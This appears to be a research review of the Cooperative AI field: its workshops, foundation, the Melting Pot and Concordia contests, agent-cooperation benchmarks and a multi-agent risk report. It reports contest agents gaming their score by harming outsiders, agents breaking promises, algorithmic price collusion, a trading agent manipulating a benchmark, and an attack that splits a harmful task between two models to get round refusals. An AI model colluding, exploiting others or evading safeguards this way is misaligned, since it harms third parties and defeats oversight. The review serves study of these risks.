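# What followed the NeurIPS Cooperative AI workshops of 2020 and 2021

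## The two workshops and the institutions that grew from them

Cooperative AI is AI research that aims to help agents, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Two one-day workshops at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, launched it as a research programme under that name on 12 December 2020 and 14 December 2021. Much of the work it draws on is older. Computer scientists were simulating groups of interacting agents by the 1970s, and economics, biology and political science each have a long literature on why individuals cooperate or fail to. The organisers thought that these fields could learn from one another, and that machine learning, whose most famous successes had come in contests such as chess and go, should turn to problems in which everyone involved can gain.

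### Conflict, common interest and the ground between

Researchers in the field sort strategic situations by how far the agents' interests agree. Two cooks making one meal in a shared kitchen have a pure common interest, because whatever is better for one is better for both. Two chess players are in pure conflict, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. Two drivers merging on a motorway both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. This is a mixed-motive setting, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. Agents can cooperate whenever their interests overlap at all, which is every case except pure conflict.

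Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), the programme's founding paper, that pure conflict is the exception. Among three or more players, some pair will usually have a reason to work together, if only against the others. The simplest games, with two players and two moves each, come in 144 logically possible forms when each player ranks the four outcomes, and the vast majority of these contain some common interest. They believe that pure conflict is also rare in real life, but they do not measure how often it occurs.

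To measure what researchers were studying, they used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by type of situation, then traced which types other papers cited. Work on pure conflict received around 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) papers, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. They call the keyword method a rough proxy, and even 15% leaves most of the citations elsewhere, so the figures support little more than a claim about relative emphasis. Researchers also had a good reason to favor pure conflict. In a two-player contest where one side's winnings equal the other's losses, the strategy that guards best against the worst case is also an equilibrium strategy, and a computer can find it efficiently. Mixed-motive games generally lack these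 properties.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguished the programme from single-agent alignment, the effort to make one AI system pursue what its developer or user intends. Cooperative AI is the study of how agents with different preferences, taken as given, can do well together. They describe alignment as "vertical" coordination, between a person and a machine that serves them, and cooperative AI as mainly "horizontal" coordination, between several principals (the people or organisations the agents act for).

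### The four capabilities

Most of the paper is about four things that cooperation can require: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It uses small games to show where each is needed.

Understanding covers the ability to predict what other agents will do, including from their beliefs and preferences. Suppose Ana wants to work on a particular research problem regardless of who joins her, and Ben will work on anything as long as it is with Ana. Ben only needs to know which problem Ana prefers to choose the right one, but if he doesn't know, he may choose the wrong one and both lose.

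In other games, both players know all the payoffs and can still fail. In the paper's version of the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2, and one who settles for a hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Going for the stag is therefore worthwhile only if a hunter thinks the chance that the other will join is above 6/11, or about 55%. Communication solves this, because a hunter who announces "stag" and expects to be believed does best by following through.

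Talk helps much less when players' interests partly conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and leaves the cooperator with −0.5. Each player gets 0.5 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0. Promising to cooperate doesn't change this, because each player would still gain by breaking the promise. Now suppose one player can bind herself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and so cooperates. This is commitment in the paper's sense, and contracts, reputations and physical constraints can all provide it.

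Institutions are sets of rules that shape behaviour, from informal conventions such as which side of the road to drive on to courts and constitutions. They can change the payoffs of a game, or link one game to the next so that a player who defects now does worse later. The political scientist James Fearon has conjectured that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem, and he gave a keynote on that theme at the first workshop.

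### What happened in 2020 and 2021

NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI* (2020) lists nine organisers for the 2020 workshop: Gillian Hadfield, Sarit Kraus, Eric Horvitz, Vincent Conitzer, Dario Amodei, Allan Dafoe, Thore Graepel, Kate Larson and Yoram Bachrach. The last four also co-wrote *Open Problems*. The paper's first draft dates from August 2019, more than a year before the workshop, and the version in circulation dates from three days after it, so it is difficult to credit later events to the paper or the workshop alone.

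The organisers invited papers on topics including bargaining, trust and reputation, markets, team formation and modelling other minds. Four people besides Fearon gave keynotes. Hadfield, a legal scholar, spoke about the norms that cooperation depends on; William Isaac of DeepMind about fairness; Kraus about agents that work with people; and Peter Stone, a roboticist, about teams whose members have never practised together.

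The programme also included work on alignment, regardless of the paper's boundaries. At least five of the 24 papers listed by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that grew out of this circle in 2021, concern how a machine can learn what a person wants. "Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" covers how to compare the formulas that score an agent's behaviour in training. "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning", one of four papers chosen for a spotlight talk, compares two ways of building a machine that is unsure of its user's goals.

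A year later five younger researchers took over: Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques, Jakob Foerster, Kalesha Bullard and Noam Brown. None had organised the first workshop, though Hughes had co-written *Open Problems* and Jaques had moderated sessions in 2020. They narrowed the subject to two questions, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021). The first was how to give AI systems an incentive to cooperate when interests partly conflict. The second was how agents that already have an incentive to cooperate can do so with partners they have never met, which is known as zero-shot coordination. Stone's talk at the first workshop had covered much the same problem. The speakers again came from well outside machine learning, including Michael Muthukrishna on cultural evolution and Ariel Procaccia on the use of random selection in democracy. The number of papers grew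 to 35, and the organisers paired junior authors with senior mentors.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

On 4 May 2021, before the second workshop, six of the nine organisers of the 2020 workshop published a commentary in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". The University of Waterloo lists the six as Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield, Horvitz, Larson and Graepel. The commentary announced the new Cooperative AI Foundation, with a commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. According to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry, the donor has since changed its name to Macroscopic Ventures. An early page of the Foundation lists five prospective trustees, four of whom (Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield and Amodei) had helped organise the 2020 workshop. The Foundation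 also took over the web address that the workshop had advertised.

People and timing thus tie the Foundation closely to the first workshop, but it is harder to establish that the workshop led to the Foundation's creation. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Dafoe worked, says on its page *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the paper "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation". GovAI is an interested party, and its page doesn't mention the workshop. The donor's published statement only endorses the Foundation's mission and mentions neither the paper nor the workshop.

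The Cooperative AI Foundation's mission is to support research that will improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, meaning an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners. The foundation concedes that the idea needs more work before anyone can define it fully. It also recognises that its aims carry a hazard, since the ability to commit to a promise also lets an agent commit to a threat. It therefore asks for differential progress, or advances that help cooperation more than coercion, collusion or general power.

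According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, its first major grant was $500,000 for Conitzer's new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. The donor itself promised the lab another $3 million. The Foundation also announced $200,000 for Christian Schroeder de Witt to join the laboratory that Foerster was starting at Oxford. The Foundation's later list of awards gives the sum as £166,370, for 2021 to 2023, and says it helped the laboratory grow faster by paying for its first postdoctoral researcher. At about the same time, Foerster co-organised the second workshop, which the Foundation sponsored.

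That list, which the Cooperative AI Foundation last updated in December 2024, has twelve grants worth a little over $3 million in total. Eight went to projects led by someone who had organised one of the workshops, spoken at one or had a paper at one. For example, Jaques and a colleague received $450,000 to study negotiation in large language models, and Procaccia received $233,264 to study how an AI system might serve a group whose members want different things. The field is small, so many of the same specialists would probably have been at the workshops and among the grant recipients anyway. The overlap is therefore better evidence of a shared community than of the workshops' influence on who got funded.

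The founding group has kept control of the Foundation. Dafoe, Horvitz and Hadfield were still trustees in late 2025, when Graepel joined them, and four of the five organisers of the 2021 workshop were advisers. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that Hadfield was chairing the board when the Foundation appointed its first chief executive in September 2026.

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists seven seminars between January and May 2022. Six of them had at least one speaker who had helped to organise a workshop, spoken at one, written for one or co-written *Open Problems*. The Foundation then lists no seminars for three years. Since June 2025 it has held them roughly monthly, and most of the speakers had no part in either workshop.

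The Cooperative AI Foundation has held four summer schools. The earlier ones introduced students to the field, and the latest was an advanced course for people already working in it. It brought 45 early-career researchers and professionals to Toronto from 3 to 7 August 2026, according to the Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026). Sessions covered bargaining and social dilemmas, much as in 2020, but many of the agents discussed were now language models, and one speaker asked whether and why powerful AI systems would obey the law.

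The Cooperative AI Foundation began offering PhD fellowships in 2025. For the second cohort it chose 14 fellows from 240 applications, 35% more than the year before. The top-ranked fellows can receive up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for three years. The Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) describes the rise in applications as a sign of rapidly growing interest in the field, though a scheme in its second year would also draw more applicants because it is better known. Foerster supervises two of the 14, and Procaccia co-advises a third. The Foundation has also taken on larger projects, including a 2025 report on multi-agent risks and a joint $10 million funding call in June 2026.

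### Later workshops

The Foundation had planned to keep organising workshops at major conferences, but no later NeurIPS workshop appears to have carried the Cooperative AI name. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) lists 63 workshops and *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023) lists 58, none of them under that name. The name is also absent from the 102 workshops accepted for December 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026). For 2024 and 2025 the evidence is indirect. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Events* page includes summer schools and two NeurIPS contests from later years, but the only workshops it lists are those of 2020 and 2021. It is unknown whether anyone proposed a third, because the conference publishes only the proposals it accepts. Competition became stiffer, with the chairs accepting 63 of 106 proposals in 2022 and 58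 of 167 in 2023.

The closest successor at NeurIPS was a workshop on multi-agent security, held in New Orleans on 16 December 2023. Schroeder de Witt, whose Oxford post the Foundation had funded, is listed first among the six organisers on the NeurIPS page *Multi-Agent Security*. The Foundation's research director gave a keynote, which Hammond (2023), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, summarises as a preview of the coming risk report. Funding and people therefore linked the workshop to the earlier two, but its emphasis was different. The call for papers, MASEC's *Submissions* (2023), set the goal of a "security blueprint for AI cooperation" and covered attacks, coercion and collusion, which *Open Problems* had treated mainly as possible side effects.

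At other conferences, the Foundation has more often sponsored or hosted events. A workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, had "Cooperative AI" as a special theme, and the Foundation paid for a prize and authors' travel. It also co-hosted an evening gathering with the Institute for Decentralized AI at ICLR, another machine-learning conference.

Two other events have only a slight connection to the NeurIPS workshops. AIhub's *#AAAI2024 workshops round-up 1* (2024) describes a workshop on cooperative multi-agent systems at the AAAI conference in February 2024. Its name is similar, and two of its four organisers, Matthew Taylor and Tianpei Yang, had written a paper for the 2021 workshop with seven others. CoCoMARL (2025), a meeting in Edmonton on multi-agent reinforcement learning, shares only its subject with the series.

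The same goes for the workshop on multi-agent learning and generative AI at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro on 27 April 2026. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 16 talks and 41 posters. Some titles, such as "Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents", could have come from the 2021 programme with only the type of agent changed. In the organisers' *Call for Papers*, Wang (2026) credits the rapid emergence of generative AI with reviving multi-agent learning.

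## The Melting Pot and Concordia contests

The Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored two contests at NeurIPS, in 2023 and 2024, that were meant to score cooperative intelligence. In 2023, entrants built agents for Melting Pot, a set of small worlds that resemble video games. In 2024, they built language-model agents (a language model with code that lets it remember, plan and act) for Concordia, where everything happens in text. Both contests used the same basic test.

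### How the test works

The organisers start with a substrate, meaning the rules and layout of a simulated world without the other agents in it. Entrants can study the substrate for as long as they like. They then submit a focal agent, the agent under test, and the organisers place copies of it in the world alongside background agents the entrant has never seen. A substrate with a particular set of background agents is called a scenario.

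Entrants also don't know how many copies of their agent will take part. In resident mode the copies are the majority, which tests whether a group can keep cooperating when unfamiliar agents join. In visitor mode they are the minority and have to adapt to how the other agents behave.

If a scenario has m focal agents, and R₁ to Rₘ are the total rewards they can expect to collect, the score for that scenario is their average:

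(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

The final score is the average of this figure over all the scenarios the organisers held out. It does not include the background agents' rewards.

It may seem odd to measure cooperation by how well agents do for themselves. An invented example shows why it can work. Seven players share a river. Each player who cleans it adds 1 point to everyone's score, including their own, and pays 3. Cleaning therefore costs the cleaner 2 points on balance, but if all seven clean, each ends up with 4, and if nobody does, each gets 0. Suppose that the background agents always clean, and compare a focal agent that cleans with one that free-rides:

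| Focal agent | Visitor mode (one copy, six outside cleaners) | Resident mode (six copies, one outside cleaner) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Free-rides | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

A lone free-rider does very well among cleaners, but six free-riders have only one cleaner to depend on. Averaged over both modes, cleaning scores 4 and free-riding 3.5. Free-riding would score higher if more than 60% of the scenarios were in visitor mode.

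The visiting free-rider also cuts each cleaner's score from 4 to 3, so the group's total falls from 28 to 24. The focal score omits this harm, and the same omission caused trouble in the first contest.

### Melting Pot, 2023

DeepMind released the Melting Pot suite in 2021 and expanded it a year later. Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel co-wrote both the original Melting Pot paper and *Open Problems*, and Graepel also helped organise the 2020 workshop. The suite was nevertheless a DeepMind project, not a product of the workshops. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which presented the expanded version, had 17 authors, 15 of whom worked at DeepMind.

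The Melting Pot contest had closer ties to the workshops. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* page lists as advisers Vincent Conitzer, an organiser of the first workshop, and Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, organisers of the second. *Melting Pot Contest*, the organisers' report (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), also cites *Open Problems* for its account of the field and for the concern about capabilities that serve coercion as well as cooperation.

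More than 600 people took part. They had to supply agents for four substrates, all of them mixed-motive settings:

- In Clean Up, seven players eat apples, and somebody has to keep a river clean for the apples to grow.
- In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant and eat berries and do best if they can agree on a colour.
- In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls for themselves and can attack their neighbours.
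- In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, eight players gather tokens that stand for cooperating or defecting, then play a round against someone they meet.

The organisers used rewards to train the background agents to behave in particular ways, and used short scripts to combine these behaviours. One type of agent cleans the river only when others are cleaning. Another cooperates until someone defects against it, then defects for the rest of the game.

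Teams first practised on 22 public scenarios. The organisers then made 51 new ones, and for ten days teams could see their scores on 12 of these and adjust their agents. In the final round, 23 teams competed on all 51, and eight of them beat the best baseline, which came from earlier published results. Almost a quarter of the final scenarios were therefore not completely new to the teams, although they never saw the background agents' code.

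Trivedi and colleagues present the eight as progress in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents are trained by reward in the same environment. But the winning entry used no learning. Its author wrote separate rules for each substrate and refined them by watching where they failed. This was feasible because the games were fairly easy to understand, and trained agents might have done better in more complicated ones.

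The winning rules relied on telling friends from strangers. In Territory: Rooms, the agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and treated any neighbour who didn't perform it as a stranger. They then tried to get strangers within firing range. Another of the top six teams used a similar greeting and thought that players in this substrate should be "extremely aggressive".

The organisers found the same pattern in videos of the matches. In one, two focal agents teamed up to eliminate the only background agent and then divided the territory. In a Clean Up scenario, the background agents would start cleaning if a focal agent did. The focal agents lined up to recognise one another, got the background agents to start cleaning, and went off to eat apples. Teams with high focal scores often left the background agents with low scores, especially if the teams' agents followed hand-written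 rules.

The organisers drew three lessons from this:

- They had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not allowed for hand-coded ones. These fitted themselves more closely to the focal score.
- They should have ranked teams substrate by substrate. The top two teams did extremely well in a few substrates and very badly in others. More varied scenarios would also have helped.
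- They should have used several measures of social welfare. The background agents' average reward, for example, would have exposed harm to outsiders.

The third lesson is the most serious for measuring cooperative intelligence, which is meant to include promoting social welfare. The organisers' formula for social welfare adds up every player's reward, but the ranking counted only the focal players' rewards. Those could stand in for the total only where focal players couldn't gain by harming the other players, and in some scenarios they could gain that way.

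### Concordia, 2024

The second contest moved to language models. Concordia is DeepMind's software library for simulations that work like a tabletop role-playing game. A language model serves as game master. It describes the situation to each agent, receives the agent's intended action in ordinary English, and works out what happens next.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results. Entrants wrote only the code around the model, such as its memory and the questions it had to consider before acting. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and could call it only a limited number of times at each step. This kept costs down and stopped richer teams from buying a better model. The organisers also gave each copy of an agent a life story that its designer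 had not seen.

There were five substrates. In the first, friends who prefer different pubs choose which one to go to, and some pubs close without warning. In the second, fruit merchants haggle over prices. In the third, workers decide whether to join a strike that will raise everyone's wages if enough of them take part. In the fourth, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. In the fifth, contestants on a reality show discuss and then play small games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

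The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Peter Stone, who had given a keynote at the 2020 workshop, was among the participants. The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. The average varied greatly between scenarios and reached almost 0.9 in one.

It is less clear how many entrants improved on the organisers' ready-made "rational agent", which served as the baseline. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* (2025), 15 submissions did better than the best baseline, while Smith and colleagues count only five. Both figures can be right, because 15 submissions rank above the rational agent in the paper's main table, but only five by a statistically clear margin.

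The paper is also inconsistent about the final, in which the best agents played one another. It gives the number of finalists as five in some places and six in others. The results list six agents, but one is the rational agent, so five submissions reached the final. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists the same five as three winners and two honourable mentions.

The rankings changed considerably between the two rounds, so an agent's apparent skill at cooperating depended partly on which other agents it played with. Taehun Cha's agent came fourth in the first round and won the final. The first-round leader came last in the final, below even the baseline, under the organisers' main rating system. Three alternative ranking methods put the baseline last but gave the same top three.

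Before the contest began, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they expected it to require. Agents did worse where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour (which the organisers also call norm enforcement), each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Persuasion separated the best agents from the baseline more than any other ability did, and the lowest-scoring agents were particularly weak at norm enforcement.

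They note that several entrants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios, so the poor results may reflect overfitting (tuning an agent too closely to its practice material) more than a limit on what language models can do. Gemma also sometimes failed to produce meaningful output. The organisers had compared it with other models, including Llama and Mistral, before choosing it, but they reported contest results for Gemma alone. The contest used only 14 held-out scenarios, all in text. The scores therefore record what entrants could do with one small model in 2024.

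### After the contests

DeepMind released version 2.0 of Concordia in August 2025. In this library, the game master is configurable and built from components, just as the players are, so people can adapt it for social science, storytelling or testing. Concordia is also used outside the contest. The United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announces a web tool for running Concordia simulations without writing code.

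There appears to have been no third contest. The Cooperative AI Foundation had announced none by September 2026, although it was still publishing ideas about how to run one. In July 2026 it published *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, in which Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University points out that rankings reward entrants for harming their rivals. If two agents meet in a tournament and only the higher-ranked one wins a prize, each gains from the other's losses, even when the game itself allows both to gain.

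Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups. Agents would play only against the other group and compete for rank only within their own, so they would have no reason to hurt anyone they met. This would provide less evidence about each agent, since with 40 entrants, each would face about 20 opponents instead of 39. The incentive to hurt opponents didn't arise in the 2023 contest, where entrants met only background agents, but it did in the Concordia final. Oesterheld expects it to matter little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where agents have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves, and more in complex games.

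### How newer models work together

For more recent models, researchers have turned to other tests. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gives pairs of AI agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent has to add a different feature to the same piece of software. The two features are compatible, but they usually require changes to overlapping code, and each agent sees only its own instructions. The agents work separately but can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if everything passes, so the agents have little conflict of interest and the main difficulty is coordination.

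In January 2026, agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 working in pairs succeeded on only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent doing both jobs. Messaging each other reduced clashing edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents left questions unanswered, broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a case in which one agent warned that a planned edit would cause a conflict, and its partner acknowledged the warning but went ahead.

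In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while the agents solved three in ten, so dividing the work does not by itself explain the agents' failures. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed as a pair about half the time.

The gap soon narrowed. In May, CooperBench (2026) published a rerun with GPT-5.5 in which pairs succeeded on 51% of tasks and single agents on 56%. Teams with a leader, a shared task list and a shared notepad reached 61%. The pairs could now also exchange code through a version-control system, so the improvement is not due to the model alone. Exchanging code led to a new kind of failure, in which both agents ended up with identical code. This happened in 32% of cases, often because each agent had copied the other's work and lost one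 of the features.

How teams were organised clearly mattered. In a smaller trial, teams passed 31 of 50 tasks with a notepad but only 15 of 46 without one. The benefit over working alone is less certain. CooperBench (2026) used different software to run the agents and found that teams passed 29 of 50 tasks and single agents 28, a difference well within chance. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) reports that, on 14 tasks whose parts depended closely on each other, agents succeeded on eight when they took turns under an agreed plan and two when they worked in parallel, while a single agent succeeded on five.

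*Relic* (2026), which describes a system for organising agents into lasting teams, reports the highest figure, 79.1% for pairs with no leader. Ordinary pairs scored 59.1% on the same set of tasks, which excluded faulty ones. In a separate comparison on 47 tasks, all with Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary pairs solved 13, a single agent solved 26 and a *Relic* pair solved 28. Good organisation therefore more than doubled the success rate of pairs, but brought them only about level with a single agent.

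### When interests conflict

CoopEval, a set of tests from 2026, is closer to the contests' original subject. Emanuel Tewolde, who had taken part in the Concordia contest, developed it with Conitzer and others. It has six language models play mixed-motive games under different rules and scores them from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the models averaged 0.072 across four social dilemmas when they played once with no added rules. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, sometimes cooperated.

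The average depended heavily on the rules. It rose to 0.587 when the same players met repeatedly, to 0.695 when they could hand their decision to a mediator, and to 0.801 when they could sign contracts that moved points between them depending on what each did. Mediators and contracts are forms of the commitments and institutions that *Open Problems* had called for.

Information about other players' past behaviour helped much less, raising the average to 0.321. Adding the histories of those players' former partners brought it back down to 0.227. In theory, all of these arrangements can support cooperation. Tewolde suggests that contracts work better in practice because they make the new incentives explicit, while players have to interpret a record of past behaviour. But CoopEval includes only one or two versions of each arrangement, so a better-designed reputation system might do well.

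Other models have almost the opposite problem. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people with several openly available models over repeated rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Most of the models cooperated more than people did, and Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions. The free-rider by the river could easily exploit an agent that always cooperates.

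The length of the history can also affect how often a model cooperates. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the small model GPT-OSS-20B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, cooperated in 99.1% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when shown one past round and in 25.3% when shown 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 100% in both cases, so the effect does not hold for every model.

*Cooperate to Compete*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes a conquest game in which players make private deals that nobody enforces. The best AI model kept its agreements significantly more often than the best human players. AI players also accepted 67.6% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for people.

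Language model agents still have difficulty with norm enforcement, one of the weak points in the Concordia contest. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tests 11 models in a public-goods game, where players choose how much to pay into a shared pot. When players could spend points to punish one another, the models that spent the most also reduced their contributions the most. Two Qwen models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

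## Research on risks from many interacting AI agents

The workshops were mostly about making agents better at cooperating. By 2025 many of the people involved were studying how groups of agents can cause harm, including by cooperating when they shouldn't. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the main work on the subject, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, in February 2025. Lewis Hammond of the Foundation wrote it with 43 co-authors, five of whom had organised one of the workshops.

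A multi-agent risk is harm that arises from the interaction of several AI agents and can occur even when no single agent is faulty. Hammond and colleagues exclude risks that would arise in much the same way with a single system. They say their work differs from earlier agendas such as *Open Problems* by including unwanted cooperation and by focusing more on how failures happen than on the abilities that would prevent them.

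### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and, if so, by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. Conflict occurs when agents with mixed motives miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Conflict in this sense includes overfishing as well as war. Collusion is cooperation that other people don't want, such as price-fixing between firms that are supposed to compete.

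To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an old model by then, on different driving conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. Because the researchers chose conventions that clash, the result shows that two competent drivers can fail together, but it doesn't show how often real agents would fail this way.

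Their example of conflict is GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all take too much. Of the 15 models tested, the best kept the resource going in only 54% of cases.

The case of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found in 2020 that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. The evidence comes from prices rather than any record of an agreement, but the algorithms would not have needed an agreement. In simple simulated markets, learning algorithms can come to collude without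 anyone intending it.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they come from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents would be better at acting on those.

### Seven risk factors

The report also describes seven conditions that make these failures more likely. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

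Destabilising dynamics occur when agents react to one another so quickly that a small disturbance grows. On 6 May 2010, for example, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while high-frequency trading programs bought and sold rapidly. Later studies concluded that the programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

Commitment problems can arise when agents cannot make binding promises, but also when an agent has bound itself and cannot back down. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if Soviet leaders were incapacitated. The threat was credible because the system was hard to stop, but this also made a false alarm more dangerous. In Iraq in 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Both examples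 show the danger of automatic action, but neither involved AI agents making commitments to one another.

For four other factors, the evidence comes from experiments:

- **Information asymmetries.** The seller of a good used car may be unable to convince a buyer that it is good, so a sale that would have benefited both falls through. Agents can also exploit what others don't know. Shearer and colleagues (2023) trained a trading agent to maximise profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark that other traders relied on.
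- **Network effects.** Small errors can build up as information passes between agents. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles again and again in different styles. At first the model could answer about 96% of factual questions correctly from the text, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. Attacks can spread too. Gu and colleagues (2024) showed that a single doctored image could compromise a simulated network of up to a million agents.
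- **Selection pressures.** Developers and users keep the agents that do well, which may favour aggressive or deceptive ones. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let successful strategies pass from one generation of agents to the next in a social dilemma. Groups of Claude agents cooperated around 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%.
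- **Multi-agent security.** An attacker can split a harmful task between a capable model that refuses openly harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. Jones and colleagues (2024) found that single models produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, while a combination of two succeeded 43% of the time.

The remaining factor, emergent agency, is mostly conjecture. The idea is that a group could have abilities or goals that none of its members has, much as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues call discussion of emergent agency in advanced AI agents "necessarily quite speculative", and it is the only factor without its own case study.

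Of the report's 13 case studies, three are historical, seven come from earlier research and three are new experiments. The historical ones involve much simpler machines than language models, and the experiments with language models used artificial settings. The report therefore makes a good case that these failures can happen, but provides little evidence of how often they will. It also says most of the risks had not yet emerged.

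### GT-HarmBench

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a wider range of situations. The Cooperative AI Foundation was one of their funders. They started with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks, and used GPT-5.1 to pick out those that involve strategic interaction. It selected 604, or 37.5%. GPT-5.1 then turned these into short stories, each structured as one of six simple games, and filtered out the poor ones, leaving 1,535. As a check, two people sorted 30 of the stories by game without seeing the payoffs, and agreed on 26.

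In one story, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each of 15 models chose for both players, once and without communication. The score is the share of cases in which the choices produced the highest possible combined payoff.

| Game | The players' problem | Stories | Average score |
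|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, but it is disastrous if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperation is best for both, but risky if the other player may not join in | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both need to make the same choice | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both need to make the same choice, but they prefer different ones | 141 | 47% |
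| No Conflict | None (included as a check) | 28 | 100% |

The overall average was 61%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 87%, and Qwen3 30B lowest, at 33%. More capable models did not reliably do better. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, scored 81%, while GPT-5.2 scored 63% and Gemini 3 Pro 46%. These models were recent at the end of 2025, but developers have since released stronger ones.

The wording strongly affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories, the models acted more selfishly, and their score in games with conflicting incentives fell by 10.6 percentage points. Given only the payoffs, they defected in about 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. This may help explain why the models in CoopEval, which uses abstract games, hardly cooperated without added rules.

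Cobben and colleagues then told six of the models about arrangements that might help. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each player raised the average score from 62% to 93%. Contracts raised it by only 3 points. Unlike the more successful contracts in CoopEval, these fixed some of the moves in advance. In Chicken, they raised disastrous outcomes from 6% to 38%, because a model that had learned the other player would give way often didn't give way itself. Letting the players exchange messages also raised disastrous outcomes, to 26%.

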